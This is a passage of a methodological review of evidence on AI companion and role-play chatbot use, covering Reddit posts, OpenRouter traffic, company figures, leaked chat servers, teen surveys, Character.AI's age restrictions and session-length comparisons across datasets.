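Sexual role-play may be common in the apps even if the share of sexual posts is low. Fabes gave each post a single main topic, so a post about a romance that includes sex could count as romance. People also have little reason to describe a sexual scene to strangers unless something went wrong.

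This happened on a large scale in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Many users posted on Reddit about their grief and sense of betrayal, and the forum's moderators posted suicide-prevention resources. A count of that month's posts would show a lot of discussion of sexual role-play, even though the app had just stopped offering it.

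People post on Reddit to get something from other readers, such as help with a fault, sympathy after an update, or reassurance that others feel the same way. Fabes points out that describing a relationship in public also lets people manage how others see it. Someone who expects ridicule may present a romance as a joke, while a member of a supportive forum may leave out their doubts. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, whose study Fabes summarises, examined more than 3,300 posts by people who had disclosed having a romantic AI companion. Only 6% of the content was explicitly positive about intimacy. Most of it concerned technical problems, moderation and unwanted behaviour by the chatbot.

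Reddit has an advantage over a one-time donation because an account's dated posts can show how a person changes. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* uses this history to compare people who engaged with companion chatbots with several other groups, including users of general chatbots and people who never posted about AI assistants. It also includes interviews with active users. This kind of research can show changes in how people write to other people, but not what they write to a companion.

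Screenshots of Replika chats are closer to logs because they contain actual messages. But a screenshot holds only what fits on a screen, and the user picked it out of what may be months of conversation because it was funny, touching or disturbing. It usually leaves out the messages that led to the reply and any replies the user rejected first. Nguyen and colleagues excluded chat screenshots from 37 consenting research participants because the screenshots contained only fragments. Screenshots on Reddit are also fragments, and nobody has checked whether the poster edited the image or coaxed the chatbot into its answer. A genuine screenshot can show that Replika once produced a particular reply, but not how often this happens or how long the conversation was.

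## Traffic measured without volunteers

Donors and uploaders choose which chats researchers see. Usage records and data exposed by security failures avoid this selection because they cover whatever passed through a system. But they usually provide totals and reveal very little about the people behind them.

### What OpenRouter counted

OpenRouter passes requests from customers' programs to more than 300 language models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The team had times, model names and token counts, but none of the text. Most of the team worked at OpenRouter and the rest at the investment firm a16z.

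OpenRouter separately sorted requests by topic, running about 0.25% of prompts through a Google text classifier that read at most the first 1,000 characters of each. OpenRouter discarded labels with a confidence score below 0.5. Customers who agreed to this paid lower prices, but apparently didn't choose which of their chats were included. The topic data begins in May 2025.

Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open models, whose weights anyone can download, processed on OpenRouter. Programming came second with 15–20%. Open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, so their role-play made up roughly 17% of all tokens on the platform. Both role-play shares may be somewhat too high, because Aubakirova and colleagues leave requests that fit no category out of most of their analyses.

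Nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labeled "Roleplaying Games", 15.6% "Writers Resources" and 15.4% "Adult". Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that people use the models less for casual chat than as "structured roleplaying or character engines". The labels are weak evidence for this because they may describe the character card rather than the conversation. The general instruction and card can easily fill the first 1,000 characters, so the classifier may never process anything the user wrote. The adult share therefore probably understates how much of the role-play is sexual.

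Two versions of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues also define role-play differently. One includes adult content, while the web version lists it as a separate category. If open models had the same mix as all models, moving adult content out of role-play would reduce the 52% to about 44%.

The study doesn't name the applications that sent the role-play requests. Some requests may come from hobbyists using a front end such as SillyTavern, and others from companies that run companion apps on rented models. Companion companies do rely on outside models. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that two thirds of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial ones and that all of Chub AI's were community-modified, but it doesn't say who hosted them. The 52% is therefore an unknown mixture of hobbyist and companion-app traffic.

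OpenRouter's customers are developers and individuals willing to set up an account with a model supplier. More than half of usage comes from outside the United States, although about 83% of tokens are in English. People who run models on their own computers don't appear in the data. The discount may also have skewed the topic sample towards people who watch their spending and away from people with very private chats, who had a reason to refuse it.

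### Why tokens exaggerate role-play

Every message adds the card and chat history to the token count again. Suppose the card, instructions and greeting take up 1,000 tokens, each user message has 50 and each reply has 250. The first exchange uses 1,300 tokens. The second uses 1,600, because its input includes the first exchange, and the thirtieth uses 10,000.

Thirty exchanges use 169,500 tokens, but the user and the model wrote only 9,000 of them. Ten exchanges use 26,500, so a session three times as long uses more than six times as many tokens, at least until the history fills the model's context window. Swiping adds more, because each new version of a reply requires the whole prompt again, even if the saved chat shows only one version.

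Suppose that 96 people each ask 20 unrelated questions, with each question and its answer totaling 300 tokens, while four people each have one role-play session like the one above. The role-players make up 4% of the people and have about 0.2% of the conversations, but they account for 54% of the tokens. OpenRouter's 52% could come from a similarly small group, or from a much larger one whose members chat briefly.

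Programming also inflates token counts, since Aubakirova and colleagues found that its requests often exceed 20,000 input tokens, far more than those in other categories. Token counts therefore exaggerate the amount of role-play relative to translation or trivia, but may understate it relative to programming. Counting requests instead would remove the effect of long prompts, although a long session would still be counted many times. Estimating how many people role-play would require the number of accounts that sent at least one role-play request, which OpenRouter could presumably calculate for customers who accepted the discount.

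### What companies report

The best-known figure for time spent on Character.AI comes from the company's March 2023 press release. MarTech Series' *Personalized Superintelligence Platform Character.AI Secures $150M in Series A Funding* reprints it as an average of "more than two hours per day for users who send a message". The average excludes visitors who sent no messages.

Later versions of the statistic dropped that condition. a16z's *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), from the firm that led the funding round, attributes the two hours to "millions of users". Business of Apps' *character.ai Revenue and Usage Statistics (2024)* (2024) gives the same figure for "active users" and notes that the company hadn't defined the term. The original statistic measured "time on site", which may have included time in the virtual waiting rooms users complained about in those months.

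The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, later gave a figure of 80 minutes a day. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports it alongside a total of 20 million monthly users, but doesn't explain which users the average covers. If a quarter of monthly users open the app each day and spend 80 minutes on it, the average across all monthly users is 20 minutes. The adults in the Stanford-led survey gave lower answers, but they were a different group reporting from memory. The earlier average of two hours and the later one of 80 minutes may also cover different groups, so the fall doesn't show that people spent less time on Character.AI.

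Neither figure reveals how long a session is. Eighty minutes could be one scene or twenty greetings that the user read and abandoned.

Regulators can demand more specific numbers. eSafety required four companies to disclose how many reports of harmful material they had received worldwide from July to September 2025 and confirmed as breaches of their terms.

| Confirmed reports | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
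|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not in its terms | 0 |
| Self-harm | 642 | 28 | Not in its terms | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |

These counts are poor measures of what people talk about. Character.AI's 642 self-harm reports amount to about one for every 31,000 monthly users, but someone who enjoys a scene or confides in a character has little reason to report it. The counts also depend on each company's rules and staffing. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, while Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff. All 47 of Chub AI's reports came from specialist organisations or individuals and concerned drawings.

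### The Chattee and GiMe exposure

In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an unprotected server belonging to Imagime Interactive, a Hong Kong developer. The server carried live messages for two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. According to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025), the exposed data included 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 people.

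Knutsson writes in *AI girlfriend apps leak millions private chats* that users sent an average of 107 messages each, which matches the total of 43 million messages divided by the number of users. But the server also carried the chatbots' replies, according to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*. If the 43 million includes both in roughly equal numbers, the average user sent only about 54.

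Two other services provide a rough comparison. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a leak at a general assistant app. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed the only developer of Seewa AI, a character-chat site that launched in March.

| Service | Users | Messages | Messages per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattee and GiMe | 400,000 | 43 million | 107 |
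| General assistant app | 25 million | 300 million | 12 |
| Seewa AI | 400 | 5,000 | 13 |

The companion apps had about nine times as many messages per user as the assistant. This fits the idea that people talk to companions at greater length, but the totals may cover very different periods. Seewa AI's average may be low only because the service was new. Since these are means, a few heavy users could account for most of Chattee's messages.

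None of these figures measures session length either, since one user may have had several sessions. Neither heise online nor Malwarebytes gives the period the 43 million messages cover, so many chats may have begun before that period or continued after it.

The exposure also revealed spending, which chat logs don't record. One user had spent $18,000. heise online reports that Cybernews considered this an exception, though several others had spent similar amounts. The developer's revenue exceeded $1 million, according to Malwarebytes. If it was close to that figure, users spent about $2.50 each on average, and the $18,000 was nearly 2% of the total. The distribution of spending might be more useful for studying dependence than more transcripts would be.

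The exposed data also included people whom hobbyist collections tend to miss. All of these users were on phones, about two thirds on Apple devices, whereas PIPPA's contributors needed a browser that could run a userscript. Cybernews described almost all of the content as not safe for work. That suggests heavy sexual use of these two apps, which news reports call "AI girlfriend" services, but the finding can't be extended to Character.AI, which filters sexual replies.

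### Two role-play servers over 24 hours

The security firm UpGuard (2025) found another exposure while studying llama.cpp, a free program for running open models. When someone sets up the program carelessly, strangers can read the prompts it is processing. About 400 llama.cpp servers were reachable from the internet in March 2025, and 117 of them exposed prompts. Fifty showed only a standard test question and 44 showed nothing. Three were running long erotic role-plays.

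UpGuard checked two of the three once a minute for 24 hours. After removing duplicates, it had 952 prompts, or about 40 an hour. It grouped them by their first 100 characters and counted 108 scenarios, an average of about nine prompts each. Five of the 108 involved children. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's research director, said almost all the role-play was sexually explicit, according to WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025).

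UpGuard's counts would miss any prompt that appeared and disappeared between two checks. They would also miss most swipes, which are requests for another reply, because a swipe sends the same prompt again. Two people using the same card would probably count as one scenario. UpGuard counted 150 messages in the busiest scenario. If each was a separate request, adding the chatbot's replies would bring the total to about 300 messages, possibly across several people's chats.

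The five scenarios are 4.6% of the total found on two servers on one day, so the figure isn't an estimate for role-play in general. UpGuard doesn't report how many of the 952 prompts belonged to those scenarios or how many people used them, and one person could have written all five. The finding does show that such role-play happens where nobody moderates it. Public datasets are a poor place to look for it, since few people would upload it under any consent procedure.

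These servers were probably closer to hobbyist use than to a companion app. Pollock thought individuals rather than companies might be running them, although the prompts were in five languages, which suggests more than one user. He also saw signs that people had uploaded the same characters or scenarios to several companion sites. If so, the personas in hobbyist and commercial chats overlap even where the models and filters differ.

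### Why leaked chats should not become datasets

Leaked chats include people who would never volunteer, which makes the chats tempting to study. Those people did not agree to take part and had no chance to leave anything out, and most would presumably have refused if asked.

Using leaked data often risks further harm, despite the usual argument that the harm has already happened. The Chattee server was open for a few weeks, and Knutsson reports that nobody knows whether criminals copied its contents, so a research copy could make a temporary exposure permanent. Removing the exposed IP addresses and device identifiers would help, but the messages and photographs could still identify people, and Malwarebytes warns that criminals could use this material for sexual blackmail.

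Some of the content may also be illegal to keep. According to eSafety, Australia's legal definition of child sexual exploitation material covers text and AI-generated material, so a researcher in Australia who stored all of UpGuard's prompts might be breaking the law.

Investigators who find an exposure have to look at some of the data to establish how serious it is, but they rarely need much. The researcher who found the general assistant's database told 404 Media that he had extracted a million messages from 60,000 users, although a handful would have proved the flaw. A better approach would be to calculate a few summary statistics before deleting the data. The median number of messages per user, the share of users who left after one message and the distribution of spending would answer several questions about companion apps without anyone else reading a chat.

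Researchers will probably face this choice again. SecurityBrief UK's *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (2026) describes an audit of 17 companion apps in which 10 had flaws that could let attackers reach stored conversations.

Character.AI's logs may also pass legally to a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and plans to sell its assets. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, while the company argued that its privacy policy already allows it to transfer the data. The question was still open on 2 November. A buyer might be entitled to hold the chats, but that wouldn't mean users had consented to research. If no suitable buyer appears, the company will close the platform, according to *An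 Update on Character.ai* (2026). Users who haven't exported their chats by then may no longer be able to donate them.

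## The age of users

Some of the most serious allegations against companion apps concern teenagers, but researchers have almost no conversations that they know a teenager wrote. Surveys roughly estimate how many teenagers use the apps, and posts on Character.AI's Discord server describe how some of them use the app, but neither includes the chats themselves.

### How many teenagers use companions

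The best-known figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report for the children's media charity Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of all respondents, 52% used companions at least a few times a month, which Robb and Mann call regular use, and 13% used them daily. According to eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 of the teenagers came from a panel recruited by random sampling, and the other 341 came from a panel that was not randomly recruited.

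The survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but also counted ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them as companions. One of the uses it listed was chatting about your day or your interests, so a 15-year-old who had once told ChatGPT about a football match could reasonably have answered yes.

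A Pew Research Center survey found a much smaller number for Character.AI itself. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, report that 9% of 1,458 American teenagers used it in September and October 2025, just before the app restricted minors. In the same survey, 64% used any kind of chatbot, a smaller share than had used companions in Common Sense Media's survey a few months earlier.

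The wording probably explains much of this. Pew Research Center (2025) asked "Do you ever use" a chatbot, and a teenager who tried one once and gave up might say no. Common Sense Media counted anyone who had ever interacted with a companion.

The two surveys give similar figures on narrower questions. In Common Sense Media's, 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support and 18% for conversation or social practice. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of Pew's respondents had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media also found that 12% used companions for role-play and 8% for romantic or flirtatious interactions. The share of teenagers whose chats might resemble hobbyist logs is therefore closer to one in ten than seven in ten.

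The Common Sense Media survey also found that 33% of teenagers chose "none of these" on a question put to every respondent, including the 28% who had never used a companion. Blake and colleagues cite this as evidence that 33% of teenagers use companions in ways the survey failed to capture, but the true figure may be only about 5%.

Pew's breakdown suggests that Character.AI's teenage users differ from hobbyists in income as well as age. Pew found that 14% of teenagers in households earning less than $75,000 a year used Character.AI, compared with 7% in richer households. People who can afford a computer that runs a language model at home are presumably from richer households.

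Newer surveys don't replace either figure:

- Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, but respondents were aged 15 to 22, so many were adults.
- Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The definition of AI shown to them didn't mention any companion app.
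- Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a survey of 1,211 people in the same age range. As the title suggests, it combines chatbots and companions in one figure.

### Character.AI's age limits

Character.AI's description of its users is too vague to show how many are minors. According to Blake and colleagues, the company says that more than half belong to Generation Z or Generation Alpha. Generation Z usually means people born between 1997 and 2012, the oldest of whom were 28 in 2025. The statement would therefore be true whether the app was used mainly by 15-year-olds or by students in their early twenties.

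About 21 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, so Pew's 9% is roughly 1.9 million people. If all of them used Character.AI every month, they would make up just under a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users. Counting teenagers in other countries would raise the share, and excluding Americans who don't use the app every month would lower it. Teenagers' share of messages could be quite different, since it depends on how much they write.

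Until late 2025, Character.AI users had to be at least 13, or 16 in Europe. Blake and colleagues describe enforcement as weak, because a child could sign up with a false age. On 25 November 2025, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with characters. According to Blake and colleagues, it was building a separate experience for minors based on videos, stories and streams, so teenagers could still have accounts. Kieserman and colleagues instead describe the plan as a ban from the whole platform.

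The new rule only works if the company can tell who is under 18. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, and concluded that age gating doesn't appear to work. That finding covers chatbots in general and includes children who used one before the rule changed, so it doesn't measure how well Character.AI has kept minors out of its chats since November 2025.

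Chats from before and after the rule come from different populations, so they may differ even if no individual's behavior changed. Suppose minors wrote 30% of sessions before the rule, and 40% of their sessions took place in a school, compared with 10% of adults'. School scenes would make up 19% of the total. If every minor left, the share would fall to 10%, even though no adult had changed their habits. If a third of the minors' sessions continued under false ages, the share would be about 14%.

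Minors who stayed also had a new reason to hide their age. Some might have stopped mentioning homework or a fifteenth birthday, so a researcher who searched later chats for such remarks could overestimate how many minors had left. Character.AI had also changed in other ways by then. Blake and colleagues note that it began applying stricter content filters in response to legal scrutiny, so a decline in violent scenes might reflect the filters, the loss of younger users, or both.

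The interaction counts on public character pages are running totals, so they still include minors' chats from before the rule. A character that became popular with 14-year-olds in 2024 keeps its high count even if only adults can now talk to it. Ranking characters by that count in 2026 would partly measure the tastes of people who are no longer allowed to chat.

### What young people wrote on Discord

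Blake and colleagues studied Character.AI's official Discord server because it is one of the few public places where teenagers talk to each other about their chatbot conversations. They observed it for eight months and collected posts from December 2024 to March 2025, before the restriction. They read 4,172 posts in the introductions channel, where members give their age, gender, hobbies and favourite characters. They also analysed 148 posts by self-described minors in channels for feedback, feature requests and stories about characters.

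| Age given in introduction | People |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 22 |
| 13–17 | 2,088 |
| 18 or over | 700 |
| Not given | 1,362 |

The paper states that 50% of those who disclosed their age were 13 to 17, but the 2,088 users in that age range are 50% of everyone who posted an introduction. They are 74% of the 2,810 who gave an age. Minors would make up 51% of everyone who posted an introduction if all those who withheld their age were adults, and 83% if all of them were minors.

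Even the lowest of these figures is probably far above the share of minors on Character.AI. The sample includes fewer than 1% of the server's more than 500,000 members. People who introduce themselves to strangers are often looking for friends, and adults may be less inclined to introduce themselves on a server full of teenagers. Blake and colleagues call the group the app's most engaged users, but they didn't measure how much anyone used it, and posting an introduction is better evidence of sociability than of heavy use.

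Women made up 35% of the group and men 20%, while 27% were non-binary, a category that included anyone who listed pronouns such as "she/they". About 13% mentioned their mental health. Among the minors, 59% had created at least one character.

From the 148 posts, Blake and colleagues identified three purposes for which young people used the app:

- **Restoration** means seeking comfort or relief. Some teenagers vented to a favourite fictional character, and one used a "moving therapist" to cope with a change of home.
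- **Exploration** means inventing and experimenting. In one story, soldiers from the video game *Call of Duty* open a bakery.
- **Transformation** means working out who you are or making sense of your life. Teenagers made copies of themselves, and a 14-year-old created a trio of "fake friends" who leave the user out.

The same teenager might do all three in a week. Blake and colleagues don't estimate how common each purpose was, and 148 posts from people who chose to write about their characters would be a poor basis for an estimate. Many posters described moving between characters as their moods and favourite shows changed, rather than keeping one long-term companion.

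The posts also include reactions that might not appear in a log. Several young users complained that adult characters made romantic or sexual advances towards their underage personas. A stored chat would show the advance, but it might not show that the user objected if they deleted the reply or left. Others complained that the chats were too restrictive, with filters that interrupted fantasy battles or villains who refused to be evil.

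### Why age is hard to correct

Reweighting a sample by age requires the age of the person behind each chat and the age mix of the app's users. Public role-play logs don't record users' ages, and Character.AI's statement about generations is too vague to supply the app's age mix.

Researchers who collect chats directly can ask for users' ages, but they usually recruit adults, as the Stanford-led study of Character.AI users did. Including minors generally requires a parent's permission. Pew recruited its teenagers through their parents, which works for a questionnaire about which apps they use. But few 15-year-olds would ask a parent to approve the release of their romantic role-play, and those who did would probably have unusually tame chats or permissive parents.

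Rules meant to protect minors also hide them from researchers. When a site or dataset with sexual content admits only adults, a 16-year-old who wants to contribute has to leave or lie about their age. A compiler who discovers that a minor wrote an explicit chat has good reason to delete it, and in some countries keeping it may be a crime. These rules are sensible, but they remove some of the chats most relevant to child safety.

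### Guessing age from the writing

A researcher could try to infer the missing ages by searching for statements such as "I'm 14" or "I have a maths test tomorrow". Another way is to train a program on writing by people of known age, so that it learns which words, topics and spelling habits are more common among teenagers.

Users probably rarely state their age in the logs. Only 24% of the teenage companion users in Robb and Mann's survey had shared personal information, such as their real name or location, with a companion. Hobbyists who clean logs for training may also remove the out-of-character remarks, where users are most likely to mention school.

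Errors by programs trained to identify minors matter more when minors are a small share of users. For example, if a program correctly flags 80% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults, then among 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, it would flag 80 minors and 90 adults. A study of the flagged users' chats would therefore cover more adults than minors.

The program could still estimate the overall share of minors if its error rates were known. The correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share it flagged, then divides by the difference between the two rates:

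(17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 10%

This gives the right answer only because the error rates are correct for these users. Role-play would change those rates. In Kieserman and colleagues' sample of the most popular Character.AI characters, 20% had a school setting. An adult who opens one of these chats may write about exams, lockers and strict parents because the greeting has cast them as a pupil. If this raised the program's false-alarm rate to 25%, it would flag 305 of the 1,000 users. Applying the same correction with the old 10% rate would then give a 29% share of minors, almost three times the true figure.

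Teenagers can be mistaken for adults when they play a married detective or a 300-year-old vampire. They may also play someone younger. One 14-year-old on the Discord server enjoyed playing a six-year-old who threw a cockroach at their father, and a 17-year-old created a middle-school role-play out of nostalgia. Creators choose a character's age and users choose their persona's age, so neither is evidence of how old the user is. Similarly, a tester's ability to write convincingly as a child doesn't show that children write that way.

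Measuring the error rates would require role-play by people whose ages are known. The chats that adult Character.AI users donated to the Stanford-led team could be used to measure how often a program mislabels adults as minors, assuming that donors gave their ages honestly. But the collection includes no minors, so it would not reveal how many the program misses. The Discord introductions give the ages of many minors but contain ordinary posts rather than role-play.

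### Excluded minors and unmarked minors

A dataset with no minors needs different treatment from one that includes them without identifying them.

| Source | Minors | Age recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI chats donated to the Stanford-led team | Excluded | Yes, for the donors |
| PIPPA | May be present | No |
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | May be present | No |
| Discord introductions | At least half of posters | Often, but no chats |

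The results from the donated chats describe only adults who met the study's entry rules. Anyone who applies these results to 14-year-olds is assuming that they behave like those adults, and can say so openly.

PIPPA may include chats by minors, since a 15-year-old could have installed the upload script. Researchers therefore can't justify calling it an adult dataset or claiming that it represents young users. This is also an ethical problem, because a researcher who publishes its sexual role-play or trains a model on it can't rule out that a child wrote some of it.

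The distortion from unmarked minors depends on whether a result is about adults or minors. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 public sessions are romantic and that minors wrote 100 of the 1,000. If all of the minors' sessions were romantic, the rate among adults would be 22%, and if none were, it would be 33%. That range may be narrow enough for a study of adults, but the rate among minors could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

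## Length, intensity and content compared, and whether selection can be corrected

Session length is easier to compare than age because almost every collection of chats records it. The Character.AI chats in PIPPA, which hobbyists uploaded, average about 40 messages, while those that users donated to the Stanford-led team average about 100. One might have expected the hobbyists' chats to be longer, since they care enough about role-play to publish it.

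The table combines figures from Gosling and Dale, Zhang and colleagues, Chu and colleagues, Behnam and colleagues, and the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M teams. It doubles any figure that counts pairs of messages. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Collection | People and period | How chats got in | Mean messages | Median | Known about each user | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPPA | Character.AI users who found Pygmalion, 2022–23 | Users uploaded them and allowed publication | 40 | 10 | Nothing | Anime, fantasy and action are the commonest character labels |
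| Stanford-led donation | 237 US adults on Character.AI, 2022–25 | Donors picked them | 100 | – | Age, gender, habits, attachment, well-being | Romance in 68% of sessions, dark role-play in 31% |
| Other Character.AI donation | 47 US adults, 2023–25 | Donors picked them; researchers removed role-play and very short chats | 64 | 32 | Age, gender, mental health, attachment | – |
| Replika donation | 45 US adults, 2023–25 | As above | 564 | 30 | As above | – |
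| RealCompanion | 10 users of one app, up to 120 days each | Every message | 2,722 | About 880 | Full dated history | – |
| WildChat, first release | Visitors to a free chat site, 2023–24 | Every chat after consent | 5 | 2 | Country, scrambled address | Fiction in 34% of English conversations, explicit content in 10% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model-testing site, 2023 | Every chat after consent | 4 | – | Nothing | 3.4% of conversations flagged as sexual |

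WildChat's median is two messages because 59% of its conversations end after one prompt and one reply. The table has no row for SillyTavern logs because the public ones come from scattered uploads that were cleaned according to different rules.

### Why PIPPA's sessions might be shorter

A few very long sessions could account for the whole gap in average length between PIPPA and the donated Character.AI chats. If 24 of the 4,664 donated sessions were as long as PIPPA's longest (11,491 messages), the rest could average 40 messages, the same as PIPPA. Chu and colleagues' Replika transcripts are almost nine times as long on average as their Character.AI ones, but the medians are nearly the same. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which covers conversations that people shared by link, the averages for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok also differ, ranging from 6.2 to 11.2 pairs of messages, but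 all three have a median of three.

PIPPA also includes many chats that users barely began. Zhang and colleagues counted "active" sessions, which may have excluded such chats. Dropping the shorter half of PIPPA's sessions would raise the mean length to between 71 and 80, depending on how short the dropped sessions were, and close more than half of the gap. Reaching 100 this way would require dropping at least 60% of the sessions.

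Duplicates may have lowered PIPPA's average too. The deduplicated version has 14,099 fewer records. If each removed record contained only a greeting, the remaining 11,841 sessions would average 87 messages. The real average is probably lower, since repeated uploads can include long chats as well as short ones.

The donation study's entry rules excluded newcomers, which probably widened the gap. Researchers cannot apply these rules to PIPPA, but when Karnam and colleagues limited WildChat to heavy users, average conversation length rose from 3.4 messages to 5.2. The same proportional increase would raise PIPPA's mean from 40 to about 62.

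Donors also chose which chats to share, and they probably shared only a small part of their histories. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, users' messages average 20.5 words and chatbots' messages 38. Assuming people type 40 words a minute and read 240, the average donor's 1,960 messages would take about 11 hours to type and read. Survey participants reported roughly half an hour of use a day, so 11 hours is about three weeks' use, yet half of them had been on Character.AI for more than a year. The estimate is rough, and three weeks would be too low if participants overstated their use.

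That choice could have changed the average in either direction. People might donate a favourite long story, or withhold it because it is too intimate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. A donor who held back romantic chats for privacy would therefore tend to hold back long ones. The study's participants had unusually intense involvement with chatbots, so the effect may be weaker among ordinary users.

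Changes to Character.AI itself are another possible cause, since PIPPA covers only its early months. Developers of the companion app Chai lengthened conversations by changing the chatbot, without changing who used the app. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned users to the existing chatbot or to one that drafted several replies and sent the one a second model rated most engaging. The new chatbot increased average conversation length by up to 70%. The same increase would raise PIPPA's mean to about 69.

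Session boundaries are a weaker explanation here because both collections start a session with the character's greeting. They matter much more elsewhere in the table. RealCompanion's mean is 2,722 messages when a session is a whole relationship, but 63 when it is a day of use. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracked households' visits to ChatGPT and started a new session whenever someone returned to a conversation after more than an hour, which turned 263,008 conversations into 409,133 sessions. If the total number of messages stayed the same, the average session would be 36% shorter than the average conversation.

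The entry-rule and product effects would be enough by themselves to produce the gap. Multiplying 40 messages by 1.53 for the entry rule and by 1.7 for the product change gives about 105. Both multipliers come from other services and the second is a maximum, so the calculation doesn't show what happened on Character.AI. Still, the gap is not evidence that hobbyists write shorter chats than other users. The data also don't support assuming that hobbyists write longer chats, which would lead a researcher to adjust their logs downwards.

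### Long sessions and heavy use

A long session is not a reliable sign of heavy use or strong attachment, because users who have long sessions may return less often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined Zo, an earlier social chatbot from Microsoft. The tenth of users with the most sessions had fewer exchanges per session than average, and the tenth with the longest sessions came back less often. Zo was much less capable than current companions, so the pattern may not hold today.

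The RealCompanion data allow a direct comparison of how often ten people wrote and how many messages they exchanged per active day. One user wrote on all 111 days covered and exchanged about 65 messages a day with the companion. Another wrote on 19 of 101 days and exchanged about nine messages on each. The person with the most messages overall averaged about 133 per active day but skipped 20 of 115 days. The mean for all ten is 63 messages per active day, but the median is about 22.

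Zhang and colleagues measured intensity with seven survey questions. Two were about behaviour: how much time participants spent chatting each day in the past week, and how many chatbots they felt comfortable talking to about private matters. The other five were about habit and attachment. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants averaged 5.0 on whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared and 3.6 on whether they felt out of touch without them.

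None of the seven questions concerned session length. The factors underlying the behavioural and attitudinal answers had a correlation of 0.88, so the team combined the answers into one score. That score can understate the involvement of someone devoted to a single companion, because they score low on the question about the number of chatbots.

The sources measure different parts of intensity:

| Measure | Companion-app evidence | Public role-play logs |
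|---|---|---|
| Time per day | Survey answers and company averages | Not recorded |
| Return visits | RealCompanion, and some donated histories | Original SillyTavern files with reliable dates; WildChat, roughly, by address |
| Disclosure | Survey answers and labelled messages | Messages that researchers could label |
| Attachment | Survey answers | No direct measure |

Disclosure would be the easiest part of intensity to compare. Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort the donated messages into those with sensitive personal content, those that mentioned the user in a less sensitive way, and those that didn't mention the user. Researchers could apply the same instructions to PIPPA, but human readers would still need to check whether the user or the user's character was speaking, and many messages might remain unclear.

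### Percentages of different things

Published content percentages can't be compared directly because each has a different denominator. Romance appears in 68% of the sessions donated to Zhang and colleagues, and an intimate relationship appears on 51% of randomly sampled Character.AI cards. Sexual content was the main topic of about 1.4% of the Reddit posts that Fabes collected, and role-play accounts for 52% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter. We can't tell from these figures whether romance is more common in chats than on cards, or whether Reddit users engage with sexual content less than other users do.

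One invented user is enough to show the problem. Suppose she has a romantic session of 30 exchanges with one character, and two exchanges with each of five others about homework, films and so on. She then posts on Reddit once, about a bug. With the token sizes from the earlier OpenRouter example, romance makes up:

- 17% of her sessions and 17% of the cards she used
- 75% of her messages
- 92% of her tokens
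- 0% of her posts

For example, Nguyen and colleagues found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of transcripts but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Both figures describe the same behaviour in the same people, but a transcript with one such message counts the same towards the first figure as one with two hundred. Reported alone, the first figure would suggest that most conversations are worrying, while the second would suggest that such behaviour is occasional.

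Longer sessions also have more chances to include any given theme. Suppose that every user message has a 2% chance of being romantic, independently of the others. A session with five user messages, about the median in PIPPA, then has a 10% chance of including romance, and one with 50, about the average in the donated chats, has a 64% chance. PIPPA could therefore have a much lower share of romantic sessions than the donated chats even if users in both wrote romantic messages at the same rate.

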